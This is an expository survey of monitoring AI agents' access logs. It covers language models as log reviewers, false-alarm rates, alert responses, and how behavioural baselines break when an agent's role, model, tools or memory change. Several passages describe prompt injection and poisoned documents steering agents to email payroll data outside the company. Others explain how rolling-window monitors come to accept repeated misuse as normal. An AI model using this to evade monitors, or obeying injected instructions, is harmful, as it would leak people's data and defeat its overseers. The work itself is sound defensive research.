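*Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* describes a method that sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones. Hospital staff and outside experts checked the results, and the data protection officer now examines questionable transactions instead of random samples. Random samples are a poor way to find rare misuse. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 will contain no harmful session 99% of the time.

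### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the ticket and the log together, so it might do the first review. An early example is *Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which uses three kinds of agent. A Decomposer divides the audit into smaller tasks, such as checking whether the websites an employee visited are legitimate. A Tool Builder writes a reusable program for each task, such as one that looks up how often the employee usually logs in, so that the model doesn't have to read months of logs. Two Executors then use these programs separately, read each other's reasoning and revise their conclusions until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. Song and colleagues added this debate because a model would sometimes find a malicious download and still conclude that the log was harmless.

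With the model GPT-3.5 and version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, each part of the design helped:

| Version | Malicious cases found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt only | 67.3% | 34.2% |
| Audit-LLM without the programs | 88.3% | 13.7% |
| Audit-LLM without the debate | 93.5% | 6.9% |
| Full Audit-LLM | 95.8% | 3.7% |

The full system's precision was 94%, but the published figures imply that about two in five test cases were malicious. If 10 of 100,000 daily sessions were harmful, a false-positive rate of 3.7% would produce about 3,700 false alerts a day and a precision below 0.3%. Song and colleagues also ran the system for five days on 21 real computers and report that it detected all four kinds of simulated attack. In pilot tests, a model's advice on fixing problems often did not apply unless the model had a specialised knowledge base.

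In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten newer models on a simulated company. Ordinary code determines every event in the simulation, and language models write only the text of messages and documents, so an email can't contradict the log. The test covers 51 days and 2,904 records, of which 96.4% are harmless. The simulated company has three insiders: a careless employee who leaves a password in shared code, a disgruntled one who reads other departments' files, and a malicious one who steals data over several days.

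Each model first looked for suspicious people in records from before the misconduct began. It then read the main log in seven-day windows and selected anyone with at least two warning signs. In the last stage, it reviewed each selected person's full record and gave a verdict. On the clean records, most models wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 (81.3%). Llama's final verdicts still earned an F1 of 0.80, the same as seven other models, because the last stage cleared nearly everyone it had flagged in the main log, but a company using it would have had to pay to investigate almost all its staff.

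The two-sign rule excluded the careless employee by design, since a password in shared code is a single event. Flynt's software scans for such events separately, and the main scores count only the other two insiders. Rules that combine signals generally have this drawback, so an operator has to exempt any access serious enough to justify an alert by itself.

Eight of the ten models wrongly labelled an employee called Chris suspicious or a likely threat. The malicious insider phones him, and 17 minutes later somebody logs in to his account from an unfamiliar computer at a home address, while Chris's own devices remain active at work. All ten models connected the call with the login, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that Chris was the victim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 misjudged him even though they had noticed his normal activity that day.

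These scores are based on a handful of people, and Chris alone accounts for the difference between an F1 of 1.0 and 0.80. The simulated records also contain clues that real logs usually lack. One field links the login to the phone call, and another links the last step of the data theft to the day it began. The models might do worse if they had to find these connections themselves.

False alarms were much more common in another 2026 test, which used logs from real operating systems. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models logs from 51 scenarios, about half of them from a public collection called OpTC. When asked whether OpTC logs contained an attack, all five models found all five attacks. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini flagged 8% of the harmless sections, Llama 4 Maverick 17%, and two versions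 of Gemini 2.5 about 80%. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may flag fewer harmless sections.

The models seldom made the same mistakes, which supports combining them. In the compact log format, 350 false positives were each raised by only one or two models, and 19 were each raised by four or five. Anand and colleagues suggest that a group of models could reduce false alarms, but they did not test this. In nearly all of the 19 shared errors, the models relied on suspicious-looking names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence" in a harmless log.

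A confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that an alert is correct. When the models did find a real attack, their explanations averaged between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5, depending on the type of investigation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models being scored, gave these scores, and two people who rated a sample agreed with each other only moderately. To avoid being misled, reviewers can ask the model to cite log entries, then check those entries before reading its argument.

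None of these three benchmarks contains access logs from AI agents. Anand and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to mislead the model reading the log, such as the injected instructions that are a risk for FileGram.

### The cost of reading everything

In Song and colleagues' most expensive kind of case, one analysis cost $0.004 with GPT-3.5 and $0.21 with GLM-4. At those prices, analyzing 100,000 sessions would cost $400 a day with GPT-3.5 and $21,000 a day with GLM-4 if a company had that many sessions daily. Single events far outnumber sessions, and Grislain, a scientist at the monitoring vendor Datadog, estimates that a large company could spend tens of millions of dollars a day if a leading model scored every security event.

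Datadog's solution has two stages. Mambark, a small language model with about 97 million parameters, learns to predict the next event in a log and gives a high anomaly score to events it gave a low probability. Each day, it passes the 10,000 highest-scoring events out of 10 billion to an AI agent, which investigates each one and writes an explanation. Grislain puts the cost of each stage at tens of dollars a day.

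That works out to less than one cent per investigation, which seems very low for a multistep inquiry by a leading model. The figures come from Datadog, which is still testing the system with a few customers. The greater risk is that the small model filters out an attack and the agent never investigates it. Mambark had an AUC of 0.88 on CERT, but AUC doesn't measure how many attacks would rank among the top one in a million events.

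The same arrangement could work for combinations. If lift selects 1% of the company's sessions, the language model receives about 1,000 harmless sessions and nine harmful ones. If the model then flags all nine harmful sessions and 8% of the harmless ones, the best false-positive rate on OpTC, reviewers get 89 cases, about 10% of them harmful. If it flags 80% of the harmless sessions, they get more than 800 cases. The actual false-positive rate would probably be above 8%, because every session that reaches the model already looks unusual.

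### Responding to an alert

After an alert, the system can record the session for later review, ask a person to approve the next step, or suspend the agent.

Recording is the least disruptive response when the alert is false, since it takes only the reviewer's time. But if the alert is true, the damage may already be done. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2014) describe this weakness in hospitals, where an expert has to examine each suspicious access after the fact. The delay matters more with agents because the whole theft may take seconds.

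Asking for approval can prevent the harm without ending the task. In the payroll example, the monitor could let the agent read the payslips and hold only the email. If 3 sessions in 10,000 contain that pair, a company with 100,000 sessions a day would get about 30 requests a day, each delaying one message. With a thousand requests a day, people might start approving them without reading them, as Meta warned. An agent that works overnight may also have to wait until morning for an answer.

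Suspension stops everything the agent is doing, including legitimate work, and may leave a task half finished. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the precision:

precision × harm prevented > (1 − precision) × cost of a wrong suspension

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system would suspend about 111 harmless sessions for each harmful one. If a wrong suspension costs $20, stopping a harmful session would have to prevent more than about $2,200 of damage to offset the wrong suspensions. At a rate of 0.1%, the break-even amount falls to about $220. An attacker could also use automatic suspension to shut down the company's support agents by sending tickets that require unusual combinations of tools and data.

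Even a correct alert can lead to the wrong response, as the case of Chris shows. If somebody has stolen an agent's key, shutting down the agent stops a system that wasn't at fault, and the thief can keep using the key until the operator revokes it. If a poisoned help article caused the behaviour, the operator has to remove the article, because suspending one copy of the agent won't stop the other copies from reading it.

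## Whether a profile stays valid when the agent's role changes

Suppose the company's support agents read a payroll record and email an outside address in only 3 of every 10,000 sessions, and the monitor rightly flags each of these sessions as a possible theft. The company then hires an outside bureau to correct payslips and makes the agents the bureau's main contact. From that day, the agents do both things in half of their sessions.

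If the operator keeps the old baseline, the monitor flags half of all sessions, and reviewers soon stop reading the alerts. If the operator retrains it on the new sessions, the monitor treats the pair as normal, even when an injected instruction sends the payslip to somebody other than the bureau. Retraining also builds into the baseline any misuse that began in the same week as the new work.

### What changes a role

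A change to any part of an agent's role can make its baseline out of date. The baseline can also become out of date if the agent stays the same but the requests it receives change.

| Change | Example | Where a monitor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Support agents must send payslip errors to the bureau | Version history of the instructions |
| New tools or permissions | The agents gain a tool that edits bank details | Permission records |
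| New model version | The provider replaces the model | Deployment log, if the provider announces it |
| Different mix of tasks | Pay tickets triple when tax forms are due | Only the tickets themselves |
| Reuse by another team | The hiring team copies the agent to answer applicants | The owner's name in a registry, if someone updates it |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar list for documents that describe what a financial firm has established about an agent. Each document is valid for a fixed period and contains a machine-readable list of changes that void it early. These include new access, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, a new owner, new paths for delegating work, and a changed model or runtime. An operator could attach the same list to a statistical baseline. The list wouldn't cover the rush of tax forms,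 because what people ask for can change without anyone's approval.

The monitor needs the agent's current configuration to apply such a list. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes software that scans configuration files for the model version, the tools, a hash of the standing instructions and the other systems the agent depends on. It runs on a schedule and after every saved change to those files. The files don't show changes made by the provider, so the software also queries the provider for the model's version.

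### Changes that nobody announces

Even that query may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated a self-adapting agent. In May 2026, an effect the paper calls coupling had an average strength of 1.18 over eight runs. In June, eight runs with the same protocol and the same dated version of GPT-4o all gave exactly zero. The paper concludes that an unannounced model update is the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the surrounding software could also produce exact zeros, and this is a single case.

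*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of Claude versions on programming tasks. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the infrastructure may have changed without notice, but one failure is weak evidence of this because a model can write different code from the same prompt.

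Neither experiment counted tool calls. No published study appears to have measured how often agents combine particular accesses before and after a model update, so the typical effect of an update on a pair's lift is probably unknown.

An agent's memory can also change its behavior while its model and instructions stay the same. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares tool use by agents with biased and neutral memories. Biased memories made tool use worse in every model tested, and the effect persisted when ordinary memory software decided what to store and retrieve. A deployment log would not explain such a shift, so operators should also log changes to the agent's memory.

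### One new tool

The most direct evidence that a role change can ruin a detector comes from agents' own logs. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on harmless runs of several applications, each built from a group of cooperating agents. The features included the number of tool calls, the duration of each step and the text the agents wrote. The researchers then altered a trip-planning application. In one test, they reworded an agent's description without changing its meaning, and in the other, they gave the agents a tool for checking the weather.

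| Application | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 25% |
| Reworded description | 90% | 27% |
| New weather tool | 100% | 89% |

With the new tool, the detector caught every harmful run only because it flagged almost everything. The tool dealt with the weather, which has no bearing on security, but the detector treated its use as abnormal because it had never encountered the tool. Rewording the instructions worsened detection only slightly, but this is weaker evidence about new instructions than it may seem, because the agent's job stayed the same. The test also covers just one application, running on the small model GPT-4o mini.

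Solomon and colleagues conclude that some changes, such as a new tool, require retraining. They report that retraining takes 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor, although the published comparison has no result for a retrained detector. Getting harmless training data is harder than doing the computation. They simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs for each application, but a company that retrains on live sessions has to be sure that those sessions are harmless.

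### Rolling windows

Many monitors avoid a separate retraining step by using a rolling window. The baseline covers the last 28 days, for example, and each day the monitor adds the newest sessions and drops the oldest. Suppose it counts an access or combination as normal once it appears in 5% of the sessions in the window. If the number of sessions per day is constant, the new behaviour becomes normal after

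days = window length × threshold / share of new sessions

The bureau work appears in half of all sessions, so with a 28-day window this takes 28 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 2.8 days, and the pair is normal on the third day. For a company with 1,000 sessions a day, other windows give:

| Window | Time until the pair is normal | Alerts before then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 50 |
| 7 days | 17 hours | 350 |
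| 28 days | 2.8 days | 1,400 |
| 90 days | 9 days | 4,500 |

The same times apply if the new behaviour is theft. A longer window gives reviewers more time to notice the theft, but it also produces more false alerts when the change is legitimate.

The number of alerts doesn't depend on how common the new behaviour is. If the pair appeared in 10% of sessions instead of half, it would take 14 days to count as normal under the 28-day window, and would still raise 1,400 alerts. Below 5%, it would never count as normal. So the rule starts treating widespread misuse as normal within days, but keeps flagging rare misuse and rare legitimate work.

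A monitor based on lift adapts much faster. By chance, 6% of sessions would contain both a payroll read and an external email. If the monitor flags only pairs that occur less than a tenth as often as chance would predict (a lift below 0.1), it stops flagging this pair once it appears in about 0.6% of the sessions in the window. If half of all new sessions contain the pair, a 28-day window reaches that level in about eight hours.

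AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends updating an agent's baseline on a rolling basis and warns that one frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of data first, then using weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It also advises teams to display anomalies alongside deployments so that they can trace a shift to a particular update. AWS gives no measurements to support these periods, and it sells the monitoring service it tells readers to use.

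Weekly windows make sense for reducing false alerts, but they give the least protection to the agents that change most often. In the example, a week-long window accepts the new pair in less than a day. An agent that receives new instructions every two weeks may also never complete a four-week baseline under one set of instructions.

Shavit's tests on agents' traces give some evidence that constantly updating a profile weakens detection. In takeovers, the profile that kept adjusting to the current session caught only half as many malicious calls as the one built from earlier sessions. The adjusting profile may have come to include the intruder's behaviour as normal, but it was also based on less history, so the tests can't separate the two causes.

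Topic models can update in a similar way. Nabaei's (2017) master's thesis applied nonparametric topic models, which don't fix the number of topics in advance, to streams of events. The model adjusts its parameters during monitoring to follow gradual changes in users' behaviour, and it outperformed earlier methods on several real datasets. None of this work involved AI agents. In the bureau example, such a model could add a topic that combines payroll reads with external emails, so that ordinary bureau sessions would no longer look like odd mixtures. It could also add a topic for a theft repeated often enough, so that the theft would no longer look odd either. The operator would also have to recalculate the mixtures of older sessions before measuring their distance from new ones, because the topics would have changed.

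### Two baselines and a record of deployments

Another approach, from Sharif's AEBA draft, uses two baselines with windows of 24 hours and 90 days. The monitor must compare new behaviour with both, and a large difference between the baselines is itself grounds for an alert.

After one day of bureau work, the pair appears in 50% of sessions in the short-term baseline and about 0.6% in the long-term one. After nine days, the long-term rate has risen to 5%, enough to count as normal under the earlier rule, but the short-term rate is still ten times as high. After 45 days it is twice as high, and after 90 days the two rates are equal. Comparing the rates directly can therefore detect the change for much longer than a yes-or-no threshold can.

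The draft uses signed deployment events to separate legitimate changes from unauthorised ones. The runtime must record each code deployment, dependency update or model version change in a signed event. The monitor raises an alert if behaviour shifts abruptly without a preceding event.

Checking shifts against the deployment record should work well when deployments are rare. If a company deploys something every day, every shift follows a deployment, and the record no longer helps tell the shifts apart. The draft's examples of deployment events leave out new instructions, new permissions and changes to memory, although an operator could record these in the same way. A surge in pay tickets doesn't follow a deployment, so it would trigger an alert even though the agents were doing their job.

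A signed event proves that an authorised party made a change, but it doesn't prove that the change caused the new behaviour. If the company deploys the bureau instructions on Monday and an unrelated injection begins on Tuesday, both changes in behaviour follow the same event. It would help if each event listed its expected effects. The event for the bureau deployment could state that agents will email payslips to one named domain. The monitor could then create a new category for that domain and keep the old statistics for all other outside addresses, so a payslip sent to any of those would be as suspicious as before.

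The draft also requires operators to preserve long-term baselines when an agent passes to a new custodian. This prevents a transfer from erasing evidence of earlier behaviour. But if the hiring team takes over a support agent, the agent's legitimate work will look odd for weeks compared with its history under the support team.

Baselines can also shift slowly, because customers' needs change or because somebody is changing an agent's behaviour step by step. The short-term and long-term baselines then move together, and the gap between them may stay within normal variation. A defender needs at least one fixed reference, such as a copy of the baseline from the last release that a person reviewed. Comparing the agent with its peers can also help, if the peers aren't changing in the same way. Shavit's tests had weak results for gradual change, which suggests that detection remains hard even with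 a fixed reference. Sharif reports no tests of the paired baselines or the deployment events.

### A separate baseline for each configuration

An operator can also start a new baseline whenever the configuration changes and keep the old one for agents still running the old version. This avoids mixing two kinds of work in one baseline, and the old baseline is still available if the operator returns to the old version.

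Keeping a separate baseline for each configuration requires more data. Three sets of instructions, four sets of tools and two models make 24 possible configurations. A company with 100,000 sessions a day can collect 10,000 sessions in a few hours, but one with 200 a day needs 50 days. Identifying configurations by a hash of the instructions increases the data needed, because even correcting a spelling mistake creates a new configuration. The trip-planning result suggests rebuilding the baseline after adding a tool but not after rewording the instructions, although one test is weak evidence for a general rule.

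Narayanan and Nagaraj would build a baseline before the agent goes live, and they require at least 500 recorded reasoning traces for the riskiest agents. In their design, detecting a new model version can automatically change an agent's status, and an agent without validated status can't run. They tested the framework on a simulated inventory of 17 agents, so its value in practice is unknown.

In access logs, 500 sessions would be enough to learn about some pairs of accesses. If payroll reads and external emails occurred independently, about 30 sessions would contain both, so finding none would be informative. Two accesses that each appear in 5% of sessions would occur together by chance in only about one, so finding none would mean very little. Test sessions may also differ from live ones because developers choose the requests.

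If a support agent moves to payroll work, the monitor can start the new baseline from the payroll agents' rates and give more weight to the agent's own sessions as they accumulate, as it would for a new agent. This works only if other agents already have the new role. No agent had worked with the bureau before, so if the company changes all five hundred copies at once, there are no rates from experienced agents to start from.

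Google's Facade does something similar for employees, updating its description of each person daily, so somebody who moves from payroll to chip design should soon match the engineers who use the design files. But its published attack test did not cover employees who had changed jobs. Other research on people offers little help. **Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns**, which used synthetic access logs, notes that earlier work has not thoroughly examined role baselines or model drift and that tests on real audit logs are rare.

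A profile based on the agent's purpose does not require a history of its behaviour. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) extracts such a profile from an agent's configuration. The profile covers the agent's purpose, authorised workflows and limits, which tool outputs the agent may trust, and where the arguments of its calls may come from. A monitor judging completed runs achieved an AUC of 0.843 with only the run itself, 0.897 when it also had the raw configuration, and 0.949 with the profile.

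An operator could extract a new profile on the day the role changes. The experiment tested detection on agents, but it did not compare results before and after a role change. The method also assumes the configuration is right. If a careless administrator tells the support agents to email payslips to any address in a ticket, the new profile will authorise those emails.

### Comparing versions before release

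An operator can find out how an update changes an agent before releasing it to customers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases and running it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes.

**RADE* (2026)* proposes a simple statistic for the comparison. For each request *x*, let *g*(*x*) be the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The drift between version *t* and the next is

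D = P(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

If 12 of 200 test requests end in a different type of outcome under the new version, D is 6%. Those 12 need inspection but aren't necessarily errors, since the new version may have handled them better. The statistic doesn't detect changes that leave the type of outcome the same. To adapt it to access monitoring, an operator could define *g*(*x*) as the set of tools the agent used, so that an added external email would count as a difference.

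Some of those differences will be random. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a change as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same version. If the old version gives different results on 4% of requests when the operator runs the test twice, most of the 6% may be noise. According to the paper, measuring only an agent's stated commitment to a policy can miss a change in what it does. An operator should compare the agent's tool calls, not just ask it whether it will protect payslips.

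These comparisons are useful for spotting common changes, but a few hundred test requests will rarely reveal a new behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000. They also can't show what customers will start asking for next month.

### Finding when behaviour changed

After release, change-point detection can estimate when an agent's behaviour began to differ. One common method, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total of evidence for a change:

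new total = max(0, old total + log₂(P(session at the new rate) / P(session at the old rate)))

Suppose the monitor is checking whether the payroll pair has risen from 0.03% of sessions to 5%. Each session with the pair adds log₂(0.05 / 0.0003), or about 7.4, to a running total, and each session without it subtracts about 0.07. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later change. If the alarm level is 15, three sessions with the pair trigger the alarm if they are close enough together. At the new rate, the alarm takes about 60 sessions to trigger. At the old rate, a false alarm would occur roughly once in eight million sessions, assuming the sessions are independent.

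The method can date a change much more precisely than a comparison of monthly averages, which helps an investigator match the change to a deployment or a poisoned document. It can't distinguish the bureau from a theft, because both make the same pair more common. Somebody also has to choose which pairs and rates to watch, because the method looks for a particular kind of change.

*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a broader index of 12 measures, with a quarter of the weight on tool use. The tool-use measures track how often the agent uses each tool, how the order of its calls changes and which argument values appear. Tool frequencies alone would miss a change in combinations. For example, support agents could keep reading payroll records in 20% of sessions and sending external emails in 30%, while the number of sessions with both rose from three in 10,000 to 600. The measure of call order might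 register the change, but combining it with the other measures would dilute it.

Any such comparison also needs a threshold that suits the amount of data. A small batch of sessions differs from a long-run baseline more than a large batch does, even when nothing has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj first set the threshold in their simulation by the common procedure of comparing two halves of the baseline data. That threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the riskiest category. The false alarms disappeared when they set the threshold with random samples that matched the comparison used in live monitoring.

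### Closer review during the change

Statistics can't show that new work is legitimate, so a person has to review some of it. For the first few days after a change, the operator can keep new combinations out of the baseline until a reviewer approves them. If the monitor groups the 1,400 alerts from the rolling-window example by ticket type and recipient, the reviewer doesn't need to read them all, because the emails to the bureau become one large case. An email to an unknown address remains separate.

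Random samples can catch misuse that the grouping hides. If 5% of the new sessions are harmful, a reviewer who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are harmful, the chance is 45%, and the reviewer would need to read about 300 sessions to reach 95%. Rarer misuse will probably become part of the baseline. Reviewers may also be too forgiving just after a change, because they expect the sessions to look strange.

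Releasing the change to a few copies of the agent first reduces both the workload and the possible damage, and it keeps the peer comparison usable. These review procedures are sensible, but no published test appears to show how well any of them works on agents.

### When the same feature means something else

A role change can also disable a detector without producing an alert. Rahman (2026), in *CSTS*, separates two questions about moving a detector to a new setting. One is whether the log keeps a stable schema (the names and layout of its fields), and the other is whether each feature keeps its meaning. His experiments use security logs, mostly synthetic and none from AI agents, but both questions arise when an agent changes roles.

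A schema problem is usually easy to understand. If an update renames *payroll.read* to *hr.payslip.get*, the monitor registers the new name as an unfamiliar tool and records no more calls to the old one. Rahman proposes translating every source into a common format before the detector reads it. In a simulated test, a detector that read raw fields stopped working when he renamed or removed them, while one that used the common format still had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.68.

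The common format may also help when a detector moves to a different organisation, but the size of the benefit is unclear. In the second simulated company, the raw-field detector had an AUC of 0.66 for detecting an intruder who moves between computers, and the common-format detector had 0.99. A separate set of results gives the common-format detector only 0.69 on what appears to be the same test without any renamed fields.

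A change of meaning is harder to notice. Rahman measures a feature's direction as

Δ = average in harmful cases − average in harmless cases

Suppose harmless support sessions use 5 different tools on average and harmful ones use 9, so Δ is +4 and a high count is suspicious. The company then gives the agents research work, in which harmless sessions use 14 tools on average. If harmful sessions still use 9, Δ becomes −5. The monitor still calculates the count correctly, but a high count now suggests a harmless session. A detector trained on the old role would rank harmless sessions as more suspicious than harmful ones.

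Rahman found reversals of this kind when he moved a detector for previously unknown attacks between the two simulated companies. Its AUC fell from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Because the detector performed so poorly to begin with, the drop is weak evidence of the damage, but it does show that a common format can't prevent the problem.

Thresholds can also fail in a new setting. In one comparison of real system logs, Rahman set a threshold of 3.97 using data from one recording system, and 74 of 181 half-hour periods exceeded it. On a second system, the highest score in 16 periods was 3.88, so none exceeded the threshold. The same thing could happen after an agent changes roles, and an operator might mistake the lack of alerts for good behaviour. Replaying a few artificial harmful sessions after each role change and checking whether they still trigger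 alerts would reveal the fault.
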